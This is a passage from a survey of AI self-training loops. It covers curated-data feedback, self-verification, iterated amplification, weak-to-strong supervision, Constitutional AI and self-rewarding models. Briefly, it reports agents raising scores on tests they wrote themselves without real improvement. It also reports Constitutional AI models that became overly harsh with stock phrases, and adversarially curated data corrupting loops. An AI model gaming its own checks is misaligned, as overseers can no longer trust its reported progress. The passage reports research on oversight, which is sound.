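Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analysed what happens if later models train on such choices. They assume that people choose an output x with a probability proportional to e^r(x), where r(x) is how much they like it. With many candidates per choice and a perfect fit to the data, the model after t rounds is

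p_t(x) ∝ p_0(x) × e^(t·r(x))

Small preferences therefore compound. Suppose a model generates equal numbers of landscapes in two styles, and people prefer one style by 0.1 on this scale. That style makes up 52% of the output after one round, 73% after ten and 99% after fifty.

Ferbach and colleagues prove that the expected reward rises every round until it reaches the highest level the first model could produce. The gain in each round depends on how much the outputs differ in reward, and this variation disappears over the rounds. Outputs that tie for the highest reward keep their original proportions, so in theory the loop preserves any variety that doesn't affect the reward.

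A preference can affect more than its designers intended. Ferbach and colleagues trained an image generator on small photographs from ten classes. When they rewarded pictures that looked like aeroplanes, the generator eventually produced almost nothing else. They then rewarded any picture that a classifier could recognise with high confidence. This reward was not tied to any class, but some classes are easier to recognise than others, and the class proportions became more unequal over ten rounds. Mixing real photographs into every round of training kept the classes roughly balanced while the reward still rose.

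A small amount of real data may not protect the loop against choices made to mislead it, and it did not in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025). *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) models users whose tastes shift with the pictures they see, so their preferences can drift along with the model and the loop no longer has a fixed target.

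### When a model can check itself

A verifier that knows more than the model can pass on its knowledge. A model that checks its own answers has no such advantage, but it may recognise a correct answer more reliably than it can produce one. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure this with the generation–verification gap:

gap = average score of the answers after filtering − average score of all answers

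If a model answers 40% of questions correctly, and 52% of the answers that pass its own check are correct, the gap is 12 percentage points. The relative gap divides this by the room for improvement, which is 60 points here, to give 20%. Unlike a majority vote, this kind of check can favour a rare answer over a common one.

For the model to improve, its answers must vary in quality, its verdicts must carry information about which answers are better, and training must reproduce the filtered answers faithfully. One round then improves the model by at least the gap minus whatever is lost in training.

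In tests on mathematics, small models such as Qwen-1.5 0.5B solved some of the problems but had no positive gap with nearly every way of asking for a verdict. When models explained their reasoning before giving a score, the relative gap grew with the compute used in pretraining. Asking only for "correct" or "incorrect" was less reliable. Most models could not improve themselves on tasks that required retrieving information.

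Whether checking is easier than solving depends on the task. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching, but one multiplication confirms that 83 × 97 works. For a long sum, checking the total usually means adding everything up again, so a model that makes the same mistake twice will approve a wrong total.

Facts fall between these cases. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, taught language models 150 invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. The models learned to recognise the right answer before they could produce it, and in most cases the gap closed with more training. Recognition also survived later training on unrelated facts better than production did. The gap appears only when a model has seen a fact often enough to recognise it but not often enough to recall it, so this finding is compatible with the poor results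 on information retrieval. Recognition is also easier when the wrong answers are implausible. A model can easily reject "Banana" as the capital of France, but in a self-training loop it has to reject the mistakes it is likely to make.

When Davidson and colleagues changed a fact and trained models on the new version, the models gave the new answer but accepted both the old and new answers as correct. Nothing in the training data indicated that the old answer was now wrong. Such a model could not be relied on to remove outdated answers from its training data.

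### A stricter look at the same answers

Lee and Liang's *Self-Verified Distillation* tests how far a model can get with its own checks. The model wrote eight solutions to each question and put every solution through three checks. It guessed the question from the solution and compared it with the real one, looked for errors of fact and logic, and judged whether the solution was correct. It repeated each check five times, and a solution had to pass every time. Training on the accepted solutions gave these results on two mathematics competitions:

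| Qwen3-4B | AIME 2026 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 59.3% | 39.3% |
| Filtered by a single correctness question, asked five times | 64.7% | 43.7% |
| Filtered by all three checks | 69.3% | 46.0% |

Breaking the check into parts therefore made it more useful, although the same model gave every verdict. The gains were less consistent for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, whose score on one science test fell slightly. When there were few candidate solutions per question, strict checks could leave too little to train on.

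Using the same checks to answer test questions, without training, took up to 168 model calls per question. The trained model needed one call and did better in five of six comparisons. Training apparently gave the model's first answer much of the benefit of checking.

The experiment ran for one round, so it does not show how long the gains would continue. It also used some outside information, because Lee and Liang chose which saved version of each model to report by testing the versions on separate questions with known answers.

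### The gap closes

When Song, Zhang and colleagues repeated the process, the gap fell to about zero within a few rounds. Larger models did not take longer to reach this point. The effective variety of the models' answers also declined.

When the model is its own verifier, convergence to the verifier's centre would look like this. Each round trains the model to produce answers it already accepts. Once it does so most of the time, its judgements no longer separate better answers from worse ones, unless its ability to judge has also improved. A closed gap therefore means that the model has little left to learn from this check, even if its answers are wrong.

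Models that revise their answers repeatedly without any training run into a similar limit. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* describes an experiment with ten rounds of self-critique in which the amount of new information per round fell by 55%. A single outside check in the third round raised it again. *A Training-Free Regeneration Paradigm* (2026) reports that further rounds of self-correction sometimes made answers worse. On one benchmark, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 54% after two rounds to 22% after four.

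### Programs, proofs, models and people

Verifiers differ in what their approval establishes:

| Verifier | What acceptance establishes | What can slip through |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | The conclusion follows from the stated assumptions | A formal statement that does not match what people meant |
| Program, such as a set of tests | The answer passes those tests | Cases that the tests leave out |
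| Another model | That model judges the answer to be correct | Mistakes that both models make |
| The same model | The answer survives a second look | Mistakes the model makes both when answering and when checking |
| People | The answer convinced a reader | Errors that are hard to see, and biases the readers share |

Proof checkers come closest to removing bias from the loop. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* states that a loop with a formal verifier can run indefinitely without accepting a false improvement. The review finds that self-improvement has generally been strongest where verifiers are most reliable, but these verifiers cover the fewest tasks.

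*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that no checker that always finishes, even a formal one, can accept every genuine improvement and reject every false one if the proposed updates can be arbitrary programs that adapt to the checker. Limiting the running time and the number of candidates makes a guarantee possible, but only for the score measured within those limits.

Programs can check a much wider range of work, but they miss more. *Scaling Causal Reasoning with Increasingly Complex Causal Simulators* (2026) describes a loop in which a model writes small simulated worlds and a program checks that they run. The check removes broken simulations, but it cannot show that the rest are realistic and varied or that they include many rare cases.

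Who writes the tests also matters. *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (2026) found that AI agents could raise their scores on tests they had written themselves without doing better on a hidden evaluation. An agent that wrongly assumes every date puts the day before the month will probably make the same mistake in both its code and its tests. Asking it to check more carefully may not help, because the code does pass the tests.

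Models can judge work that no program can check, but their judgments become less reliable as the model they are checking changes. *VeriFine* (2026) argues that the verifier has to adapt too, and that a loop eventually reaches the limit of what its verifier can judge. It proposes recalibrating the verifier with a small amount of human guidance, concentrated on the new kinds of failure that appear during training.

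## Can answers to easy problems supervise harder ones?

A self-training loop that keeps improving its model will eventually need labels for problems that neither the verifier nor the people running the loop can judge. One proposal is to build those labels from answers to easier problems, which the model already tends to get right.

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, call their version iterated amplification. Take a person who has to choose between two designs for a city's transit system. The whole question is too big to judge at a glance, but the person can ask smaller ones, such as what each design would cost and which routes it would serve badly. The current model answers those, and the person weighs up the answers. A round works as follows:

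1. A person splits a question into parts, the model answers the parts, and the person combines the results into an answer.
2. A second model learns to imitate the person's share of the work, which saves human time.
3. The two models together answer many more questions in the same way.
4. The first model trains to give those combined answers directly, without the intermediate steps. It then answers the parts in the next round.

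At the start the model's answers are useless, so it learns only from questions that the person can answer alone. Once it can handle those, the person can use it to answer slightly harder ones. Their joint answers need to be only a little better than the model's own for it to keep learning. If this continues, the model should end up approximating the answers of a huge team of people working together. The process has no outside score, such as who won a game, so human values enter through the way the person splits the questions and combines the answers.

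Christiano and colleagues tested the idea on five small algorithmic tasks. In one, the model had to say where an item ends up after k repetitions of the same shuffle of 64 items. To find its place after 2k shuffles, you find its place after k and then apply k more. A program did the splitting in place of a person, and the model received correct answers to the simplest questions, such as where a single shuffle sends an item. The model learned all five tasks almost as quickly as one trained on the true answers, with about twice the computation per question. The program had to answer between 6,000 and 24,000 queries about how to split and combine, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of labelled examples.

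A model can therefore learn from its own combined answers without drifting, at least when the splitting rule and the answers to the simplest questions are correct. The experiments did not test whether people can split real questions like the one about transit. The researchers could also compute every true answer, and their training questions already covered every part the method would ask about.

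### When every part has to be right

Suppose an answer has 13 parts that must all be right, and errors in different parts are independent. If the model gets each part right with probability a, it gets the whole answer right with probability a¹³. That is about 92% when a is 99.4%, and about 5% when a is 79.9%.

Errors can also build up from one level of difficulty to the next. In the shuffling task, each doubling of k needs two correct answers from the level below. If the model is right 99% of the time at one level, and training neither adds nor removes errors, its accuracy at the next six levels will be 98%, 96%, 92%, 85%, 72% and 53%. At each level, Christiano and colleagues found that the combined answers were slightly less accurate than the model's own answers one level down, and that the model that learned from them was slightly less accurate still. But the model trained on all the levels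 together, so errors at lower levels could keep shrinking.

Retraining can also repair some of the labels, as self-training does when wrong labels are scattered among correct neighbours. Checks between steps help too. In a task that required finding the shortest path through a network, the program confirmed that a proposed first step was a legal move and, when it had two candidates, compared them. If a check like this repaired three-quarters of the wrong parts, accuracy per part would rise from 79.9% to about 95%, and the chance of getting all 13 parts right would rise from 5% to 51%.

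Errors in different parts may not be independent either. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (Shin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of ten parts that are each right 90% of the time. The combined answers are right 90% of the time if the errors all fall on the same problems, 35% if the errors are independent, and 0% if no two errors fall on the same problem.

They prove that, when the combining rule is valid and any wrong part spoils the answer,

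largest error rate of any part ≤ error rate of the whole ≤ sum of the parts' error rates

If an answer has 13 parts and each is right 99.4% of the time, the whole answer is right between 92.2% and 99.4% of the time, however the errors are related. If each part is right 79.9% of the time, the range is 0% to 79.9%. When errors tend to occur in the same answers, more of the labels are right, but the wrong labels may have more in common, and training cancels errors that follow a pattern less well than scattered ones.

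### Longer sums from a model's own labels

A model can also label slightly harder problems without splitting them. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on 2 million correct sums of numbers with up to 16 digits. They had it answer 50,000 sums with 17-digit numbers, added its unfiltered answers to the training data, and repeated the process with 18 digits and beyond. After enough rounds, it could add 100-digit numbers almost perfectly. The method relies on a network trained on numbers with up to n digits correctly answering most sums with n + 1 digits.

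Those numbers were written with the last digit first, which makes addition easier for this kind of network. With numbers in the usual order, accuracy started to fall after a few rounds. Lee and colleagues call this an error avalanche. Wrong labels on n-digit sums make the network worse at n + 1 digits, so its next set of labels contains more errors, and so on until it fails.

Many of the wrong answers were too short because the network had dropped digits. Lee and colleagues could therefore filter the labels without knowing the true answers, by discarding any more than two digits shorter than the longest in the batch. With this filter, a network that started with sums of up to 10 digits stayed above 98% accuracy on sums of up to 70 digits after 60 rounds.

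In the multiplication experiments, five networks trained from different random starting points answered each problem, and an answer was kept only if at least four of them agreed. On products of a five-digit and a six-digit number, the networks averaged 31% accuracy, but the answers kept by this filter were 93.3% correct. Without any filter, accuracy on six-digit by six-digit products was 13.7% after seven rounds of training on the networks' own answers. With this filter and a second one, networks that had started with five-digit numbers could multiply nine-digit ones almost perfectly by round 31. On mazes, filtering by agreement among three networks worked about as well as using a program that checked every move and the endpoint.

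Agreement helps because separately trained networks tend to make different mistakes, and two wrong answers with a dozen digits rarely match by chance. It would not remove a mistake that all five networks had learned.

To test how many errors a loop can tolerate, Lee and colleagues put wrong labels into round 5 or round 20 and ran five more rounds. Random numbers as labels did less harm than realistic mistakes, such as missing digits or digits that were off by one. The network tolerated more errors in round 20 than in round 5. Its accuracy on the 19-digit sums it had mislabelled fell further over later rounds, even in runs where it kept learning to add longer numbers. It seems to have memorised some wrong answers as exceptions without generalising from them.

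The approach needs a clear measure of difficulty, a supply of slightly harder problems, and a model that can handle them. Shin and colleagues found that the last condition can easily fail. They started with networks trained on sums of 3 to 7 digits and used the same length filter, raising the length by one digit per round. The networks learned nine-digit sums in the first round but didn't learn anything longer in the next fifteen rounds. Most of their ten-digit labels were wrong, and the filter can't detect a wrong sum that has the right number of digits.

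### Joining short answers into long ones

When Shin and colleagues built the labels from shorter sums instead, networks that started from the same point reached 23 digits in eight rounds, with at least 97% accuracy at every length. They also studied two other tasks. In grid navigation, a network finds a route through a chain of small rooms, and a program joins the routes through single rooms with the moves along the corridors between them. In the longest-run task, a network finds the longest block of repeated symbols in a string, and the program joins two strings and keeps the longer of their blocks.

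The table gives accuracy in per cent on problems larger than those in the original training. "Direct" means the network labelled each whole problem itself.

| Task | Before | Direct labels | Joined labels | Joined labels, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grids of 2 to 13 rooms | 0.0 | 0.0 | 80.9 | – |
| Sums of 8 to 23 digits | 0.0 | 0.0 | 33.5 | 93.7 |
| Longest run, 11 to 83 symbols | 59.8 | 75.9 | 97.0 | 97.6 |

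Each task illustrates a different way for the method to fail.

A network that began with 99.4% accuracy on single rooms finished with an average of 80.9% on grids of 2 to 13 rooms, while one that began with 79.9% finished with 19.4%. The joining rule for grids is always valid, so every wrong label came from a wrong route through some room. The next table compares the accuracy of the labels for 13-room grids with the accuracy expected from the starting network if errors were independent.

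| Accuracy on one room at the start | Correct 13-room labels, predicted | Correct 13-room labels, last round |
|---|---|---|
| 79.9% | 5% | 22.9% |
| 90.4% | 27% | 51.5% |
| 95.0% | 51% | 67.8% |
| 99.4% | 92% | 95.3% |

The labels were better than predicted, especially for the weaker networks. The likely reason is that retraining had improved the networks on single rooms. A figure of 22.9% corresponds to solving about 89% of rooms. Related errors probably don't explain the better labels, because in the first round the weakest of these networks got 38.1% of its two-room labels wrong, almost exactly what independent errors would give.

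However, training on mostly correct labels did not guarantee that the network could solve the grids. With the strongest start, about 95% of the labels for 13-room grids were right, but the network solved only 47% of 13-room grids after training on them.

The program labels long sums by joining the answers to shorter ones, which gives a wrong label whenever a 1 should carry between blocks, even if the short answers are correct. For example, it splits 1160 + 2245 into 11 + 22 = 33 and 60 + 45 = 105, then joins the results to get 33105. The correct answer is 3405, because the 1 in 105 should carry into the left-hand block. Longer sums have more boundaries for a carry to cross, so the share of correct labels for the newest lengths fell from 38.0% in the first round to 3.2% in the last.

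The filter removed every sum in which a carry crossed a boundary between blocks. The network still learned to solve such sums, presumably because it had practised carrying inside the blocks and applied the same operation at the boundaries. Its average accuracy on the longer test sums was 93.7%, although only 23.3% of them had no carry across a boundary.

**Missing coverage.** Joining 01111 and 11200 creates a run of six 1s, but the rule takes the longer of the two original runs and gives four. A filter can discard such strings, but the training data then contains no correctly labelled string with a longer run than its parts had. Shin and colleagues built test strings in which the run across the join was longer than any run in either half. When it was three symbols longer, accuracy was close to zero with or without the filter, although the network's overall score was above 97%.

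More rounds don't help, because training barely penalises a network for never giving answers outside the usual range. If one accepted example in 1,000 needs such an answer, the network loses only 0.1% accuracy on its training data, and if none do, it loses nothing.

### Commands and chains of questions

Shin and colleagues then tried the method on language models and more realistic tasks. In one experiment, a 2-billion-parameter model wrote commands for processing text. It had learned 119 single commands, such as `head -5` for "output the first 5 lines" and `sort -r` for "sort in descending order". A program joined its answers into pipelines, in which each command works on the output of the one before. Over three rounds, the model trained on pipelines of two, three and four commands.

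The model trained on joined labels got between 83% and 94% of test pipelines right at every length from two to six commands, including lengths longer than any in its training. With direct labels, accuracy never rose above 11%. From the first round to the third, the share of correct labels fell from 90.6% to 80.6% for joined labels and from 7.9% to 0.5% for direct ones. Part of the early gain came from format, because the original model had answered about 70% of multi-step instructions with a single command.

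Accuracy also depended on which commands the training pipelines covered. The researchers kept 30 of the commands out of these pipelines, though the model still practised them individually. Average accuracy was 88% on pipelines with none of the 30 commands, 73% on pipelines with one, and 46% on pipelines made up entirely of them. Guo and colleagues' iterative back-translation likewise depended on real text that contained the missing combinations.

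The other experiment used questions that take several steps to answer, such as "What year did the person who issued the Royal Proclamation of 1763 die?" The model first answers who issued it (King George III) and then when he died (1820). The data set included a breakdown of each question, so the model did not have to produce one. After three rounds, models trained on joined labels scored 11 to 17 percentage points higher than those trained on direct labels, at all three sizes tested.

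In the first round, 45% of the smallest model's joined labels were correct, compared with 65% of the largest model's. Most of the incorrect labels went wrong at the final step. Some labels were correct despite a wrong step. In the third round, 37% of the largest model's labels were correct even though at least one step differed from the official answer, but some of those steps may have differed only in wording.

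### Splitting once or every time

If a model can solve a problem in parts, engineers could skip the training and split every problem when it arrives. Shin and colleagues compared the two approaches by their percentages of correct answers.

| Test | Original model, whole problem | Original model, in parts | Retrained model, whole problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grids of 2 to 13 rooms | 0.0 | 88.6 | 80.9 |
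| Pipelines of 2 to 6 commands | 5.2 | 94.9 | 88.1 |
| Two-step questions (9 billion parameters) | 43.1 | 63.4 | 59.2 |
| Four-step questions (9 billion parameters) | 38.3 | 43.9 | 51.5 |
| Sums of 8 to 23 digits | 0.0 | 23.2 | 93.7 |
| Longest run, 11 to 83 symbols | 59.8 | 87.9 | 97.6 |

On grids and pipelines, where the rule for combining answers always works, splitting gave better results than retraining. Retraining mainly helped by letting the model answer in one call, without anyone having to supply the parts. On sums and runs, where the rule sometimes fails, the retrained network did better than the procedure that produced its labels.

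The result for sums is more encouraging for iterated amplification, because the network learned something more general than the rule used to train it. But the filter worked because the researchers knew exactly when the rule fails. For a question like which transit system to choose, people may not know which considerations interact, in which case they couldn't discard the cases where combining the separate answers gives a wrong one.

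Joined labels can also prepare a model for reinforcement learning with true answers. On a task that applied five operations to a string, a model trained with reinforcement learning alone never produced a correct answer, so it had no reward to learn from. When the model was first trained briefly on 512 joined labels, 77% of them correct, it reached 19.2% with half as much generated text. On a programming task where reinforcement learning alone already worked, the gain was much smaller, from 54.3% to 55.6%, again with half the text.

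### A stronger student with a weaker teacher

Another way to reach harder problems is to have each model supervise a stronger one. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used this as a stand-in for people supervising models more capable than themselves. They trained a small model on true labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels. To measure the result, they calculated how much of the gap between the two models the student had closed:

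gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

The ceiling is the larger model's score when it trains on true labels. If the supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling is 90% and the student scores 75%, the student has recovered half the gap.

Students beat their supervisors in almost every case. When a supervisor at the level of GPT-2, a much older model, trained GPT-4 on 22 language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap. On chess puzzles, students recovered more than 40% when the supervisor was only slightly weaker, but almost nothing with the weakest supervisors. When the task was to predict which chatbot replies people prefer, students usually recovered only about 10%.

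The likely explanation is that a large student has already learned a great deal from its original training text, so it does not have to learn the task from its supervisor. Even faulty labels can indicate which of its abilities to use. Lang and colleagues' theory suggests that the supervisor's mistakes may also be hard for the student to fit. Larger students copied fewer of these mistakes than smaller students did, although they had more capacity to copy them.

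Students still copied some of their supervisors' errors. Burns and colleagues found that students agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right. When the supervisor was much weaker than the student, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training data. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap, but finding that moment requires true labels. They also tried rewarding the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when these contradicted the supervisor's labels. With the weakest supervisor and the strongest student, this raised the share of the gap recovered on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. It helped less, or did harm, when the two models were close in ability.

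*From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) describes a similar rise and fall in a small simulation. With 75 labelled examples, the student fitted its labels perfectly and stayed close to its supervisor's accuracy. With 2,000, it became more accurate than the supervisor. With 20,000, it improved early in training and then got worse.

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested the role of earlier training by using hundreds of saved versions of two families of language models as students. Early versions failed to beat their supervisors, and later ones succeeded after a fairly sharp transition. Their theory describes a simplified student with parameters w, where the correct parameters are v. If the student starts close enough to v, then

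pull towards v ≥ μ‖w − v‖² − φ‖w − v‖

Here μ measures how strongly the task pulls the student towards the right answer, and φ bounds how far the supervisor's bias can distort each update. The right-hand side is positive only when the distance from v exceeds φ/μ. Training therefore improves the student up to a point that depends on the supervisor's bias, much as a biased verifier limits how much a self-training loop can improve a model. A randomly initialized student learns nothing in this setting, even from true labels.

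Earlier training also mattered in the experiments by Rahman and colleagues. The Llama models that failed to generalise in mathematics often answered their training questions correctly but gave reasoning that did not support those answers, which suggests that the models had memorised them.

These experiments may make the problem look easier than it will be. Burns and colleagues point out that their student models learned from text by people who could do the tasks well, and that abilities beyond the human level may be harder to draw out. Future models will also represent human judgment in detail, so human errors may be easier for them to copy than small models' errors are for today's large models.

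### Adding links to the chain

If a large gap between teacher and student causes problems, several smaller steps might work better. Burns and colleagues tested this by adding two models of intermediate size, so that each model supervised the next larger one. On chess puzzles, the chain recovered more of the gap than direct supervision did, particularly for the largest students. It helped only a little on language tasks in preliminary tests, and it did not help on human preferences. Chess was the only one of these where students recovered less of the gap as it widened, so it had the most to gain from smaller steps.

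In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) ran a similar chain on chess puzzles, using openly available models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters. They also tested a filter, a small network that uses a teacher's internal activity to estimate whether the teacher's answer is right. The table shows the percentage of puzzles that students of three sizes solved.

| Source of labels | 4 billion | 8 billion | 14 billion |
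|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest model | 27.0 | 33.7 | 38.1 |
| Chain | 30.1 | 34.2 | 39.1 |
| Smallest model, filtered | 35.4 | 38.0 | 44.1 |
| Chain, filtered | 36.9 | 40.1 | 48.2 |
| True labels | 36.2 | 37.0 | 40.0 |

The smallest model scored 6.9%, so the students surpassed their supervisor by a wide margin. For the largest student, the chain added one point without the filter, which is weaker than the 2023 result, and about four points with the filter.

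Filtered labels beat true labels here mainly because of which puzzles the filter selected. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues kept those puzzles but replaced the smallest model's moves with the official solutions, the largest student's score went from 44.1% to 43.6%. The selected puzzles tended to be easier, but a random selection of equal difficulty gave only 35.9%, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the gain. Filtered labels did not beat true labels in every model family. The largest OLMo student scored 41.5% with filtered labels from the smallest OLMo model and 54.5% with true labels.

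The filter has to learn from problems with known answers. Chess has plenty of those at every level, but for work that people can't judge, the filter would have to learn from easier problems. Uzunoğlu and colleagues tested this in mathematics by training filters on easier problems and using them to select answers to harder ones. Students recovered 89% to 92% of the improvement that true labels would have brought, compared with 73% to 85% without a filter. The filters became less reliable when the researchers used them on a different kind of task, such as chess after training on multiple-choice questions.

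## What happens when a model judges its own conduct?

Some requests have no right answer, such as a request for advice on telling a friend that her business plan is bad, or for help getting into a neighbour's wifi network. They differ in this from a long sum, which has a right answer even if nobody training the model knows it. Training a model on such requests requires judgements of quality, honesty or harm. With AI feedback, a model makes those judgements, often the same one that wrote the replies.

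### A written constitution and a model to interpret it

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, trained a chatbot to avoid harmful replies without asking people to label any reply as harmful. They started with a model that human feedback had made helpful but not harmless. The method works as follows:

1. Give the helpful model a prompt designed to provoke a harmful reply, and let it answer.
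2. Pick one of 16 written principles at random. Ask the model to criticise its answer in the light of that principle and then to rewrite it. Do this four times.
3. Train a pretrained model on the rewritten answers, along with ordinary helpful ones.
4. Have the resulting model write two replies to each provoking prompt. Ask a feedback model which reply better fits a principle, again picked at random from a set of 16, and record the probability it gives to each.
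5. Train a preference model, which scores replies, on these verdicts and on human verdicts about helpfulness.
6. Use the preference model's scores as the reward in reinforcement learning.

In the wifi example, the model first recommended an app for getting into the neighbour's network. It then criticised that answer because doing this would invade the neighbour's privacy, and its rewritten answer advised against it.

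| Part of the training | What people supplied | What models supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Provoking prompts for steps 1 to 4 | 42,496 | 140,335 |
| Helpfulness | 135,296 comparisons of replies | The replies |
| Harmlessness | The principles and a few worked examples | Critiques, rewritten answers and 182,831 comparisons |

The principles are fixed, but a model interprets them in each case. One principle is to choose the reply that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. If the feedback model treats a warm tone as a sign of harmlessness, warm replies will gain a small advantage under every principle, so drawing principles at random will not average out this bias.

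Something like this may have happened when the models were trained too much and became overly harsh or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most replies to provocative prompts. People noticed the problem when they read the output, and rewriting the principles to discourage such reactions seemed to help.

The method still worked well. At a given level of helpfulness, crowdworkers judged the final models less harmful than models trained on human harmlessness labels. The comparison somewhat favours the AI feedback, because these crowdworkers were told to prefer an explained refusal to an evasive one, while the workers who produced the older human labels had tended to reward evasion.

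Many of the model's critiques were inaccurate or overstated, and for large models, skipping them made no noticeable difference to how harmless the rewritten answers were. The model could apparently improve an answer without correctly explaining what was wrong with it.

This was also close to a single round, because Bai and colleagues did not update the preference model during reinforcement learning. They proposed that later work update it with fresh AI feedback, which would automate the whole process. They also warned that needing less human feedback makes it easier to release systems that people have not observed closely.

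### One model that answers and judges

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, let the judge change along with the model. They trained Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written replies and 1,630 examples of how to judge a reply. A model had written the judgements in those examples, but the researchers kept only the ones whose rankings matched human rankings.

In each round, the model wrote four replies to each new request and scored every reply out of five three times. The researchers paired the highest-scoring reply with the lowest-scoring one and trained the model on these pairs using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the first reply more likely relative to the second. The retrained model wrote and judged the replies for the next round.

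| | Before self-judging | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers preferred to GPT-4 Turbo's | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Average answer length (characters) | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| Agreement with people on which of two replies is better | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Accuracy on school mathematics (GSM8K) | 60.3% | 59.3% | 57.7% |
| Accuracy on hard science questions (ARC-Challenge) | 57.5% | 54.5% | 53.1% |

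(Yuan and colleagues count the initial training as a first iteration, so they describe this as three iterations.)

GPT-4 made the comparisons in the first row. Language-model judges tend to favour long answers, and the researchers acknowledge that length may explain part of the gain. They also compared answers to 50 requests themselves, without knowing which model had written each answer, and found the same trend. So the answers probably improved, though by less than the first row suggests.

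The model also became a better judge, but mostly before the loop began. Without the judging examples, it agreed with people on 65.1% of pairs. Training on the examples raised agreement by 13.6 percentage points, and two rounds of self-judging raised it by another 3. Its judgements also depended heavily on the wording of the scoring instructions. With a different five-point scale, the model without the judging examples agreed with people only 26.6% of the time.

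The training used more outside help than the method's name suggests. A separate chat model, Llama 2-Chat, wrote the new requests, and Claude 2 compared saved versions of the model to decide when to stop training. The researchers did not test the models for safety.

### Longer answers and a judge of judges

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) attributes the growth in reply length to the judge's bias toward long replies. Its remedy is to treat replies with nearly equal scores as ties, then choose the shortest of the highest-scoring replies and reject the longest of the lowest-scoring ones. This adds a human correction to the training loop, which works only for biases that people already know about and can measure.

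The paper also argues that self-rewarding levels off because nothing trains the model to judge, so it gives the model a third job as meta-judge. The model scores each reply to a request 11 times, and the method picks the reply whose scores vary most. The meta-judge compares the written judgements of that reply in pairs, and DPO trains the model to write judgements like the winner.

The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the answers of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to those of GPT-4 Turbo, after a correction for length.

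| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rewarding with length control | 25.5% | 26.9% | 30.4% | 34.9% | 35.5% |
| With a meta-judge as well | 25.5% | 27.9% | 32.7% | 35.5% | 39.4% |

The version with a meta-judge gained 4 points in the last round, while the version without one gained only 0.6. The meta-judge trained the judge only in the first two rounds, so this difference must come from the lasting effects of that training or from chance.

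A meta-judge can also make the kinds of errors it is meant to catch. It favoured longer judgements, and its verdicts could depend on which judgement came first, so the researchers had to correct for both. If the model is wrong about what makes a reply good, it may prefer the judgement that makes the same mistake.

### When the replies become too similar

Self-rewarding needs a contrast between good and bad replies, but successful training reduces that contrast. In *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o-mini to score the chosen and rejected replies from each round. Over four rounds, the gap between the scores shrank to about a ninth of its original size. The model's internal representations of the two replies also became more similar.

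This matters because of the form of the DPO update:

update ∝ (1 − σ(r)) × [∇ log p(chosen) − ∇ log p(rejected)]

Here r measures how far training has already separated the two replies, and σ maps r to a number between 0 and 1. If the replies are near-paraphrases, almost the same parameter change makes either one more likely, so the two gradients nearly cancel and the model stops learning.

The repair uses the original model's replies as the rejected ones whenever they score lower than the current model's worst reply. It also trains a temporary "future" model and uses that model's replies as the chosen ones if they score higher. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, two rounds of this reached a length-corrected win rate of 27.9%, compared with 19.9% for four rounds of ordinary self-rewarding. Four rounds with only the first change reached 25.7%, so replacing the rejected replies accounts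 for most of the gain.

Restoring the contrast gives the model something to learn from, but it doesn't make the judge more accurate. If the judge wrongly prefers confident answers, comparing a new confident answer with an old hesitant one will teach that preference more effectively.

Two replies can also be equally good without being alike. The gradients then don't cancel, and the model learns from a verdict that is little better than a coin toss. Wang, He and colleagues (2024), in *CREAM*, tried to detect such verdicts by asking whether they last. After each round, the current model and its predecessor both rank five replies to each request. Let C be the average share of pairs that the two models put in the same order. The training loss is then

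C × loss(best over worst) + (1 − C) × loss(worst over best)

This is ordinary DPO if the models agree on every pair, but if they agree on half, the two terms train the model to have no preference. Similarly, Bai and colleagues found that a feedback model that reasoned step by step before choosing was nearly always certain, and that training went better when they limited its probabilities to between 40% and 60%.

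*CREAM* ranks replies by how much more probable they have become since the researchers began training the model, because models of around 7 billion parameters were poor at giving written verdicts. The tests were multiple-choice questions and school mathematics, so an answer key could show what the loop was doing. These are average accuracies for Llama 3, which scored 80.2% before the first round:

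| Round | Plain self-rewarding | With the consistency rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81.0% | 81.7% |
| 2 | 80.7% | 83.4% |
| 3 | 79.3% | 83.7% |
| 4 | 75.6% | 83.1% |
| 5 | 68.6% | 82.7% |

The plain loop improved once and then declined at an increasing rate. A study that stopped after two rounds, as Yuan and colleagues' did, would have missed most of that decline. The rule prevented the decline, but accuracy still peaked in round 3.

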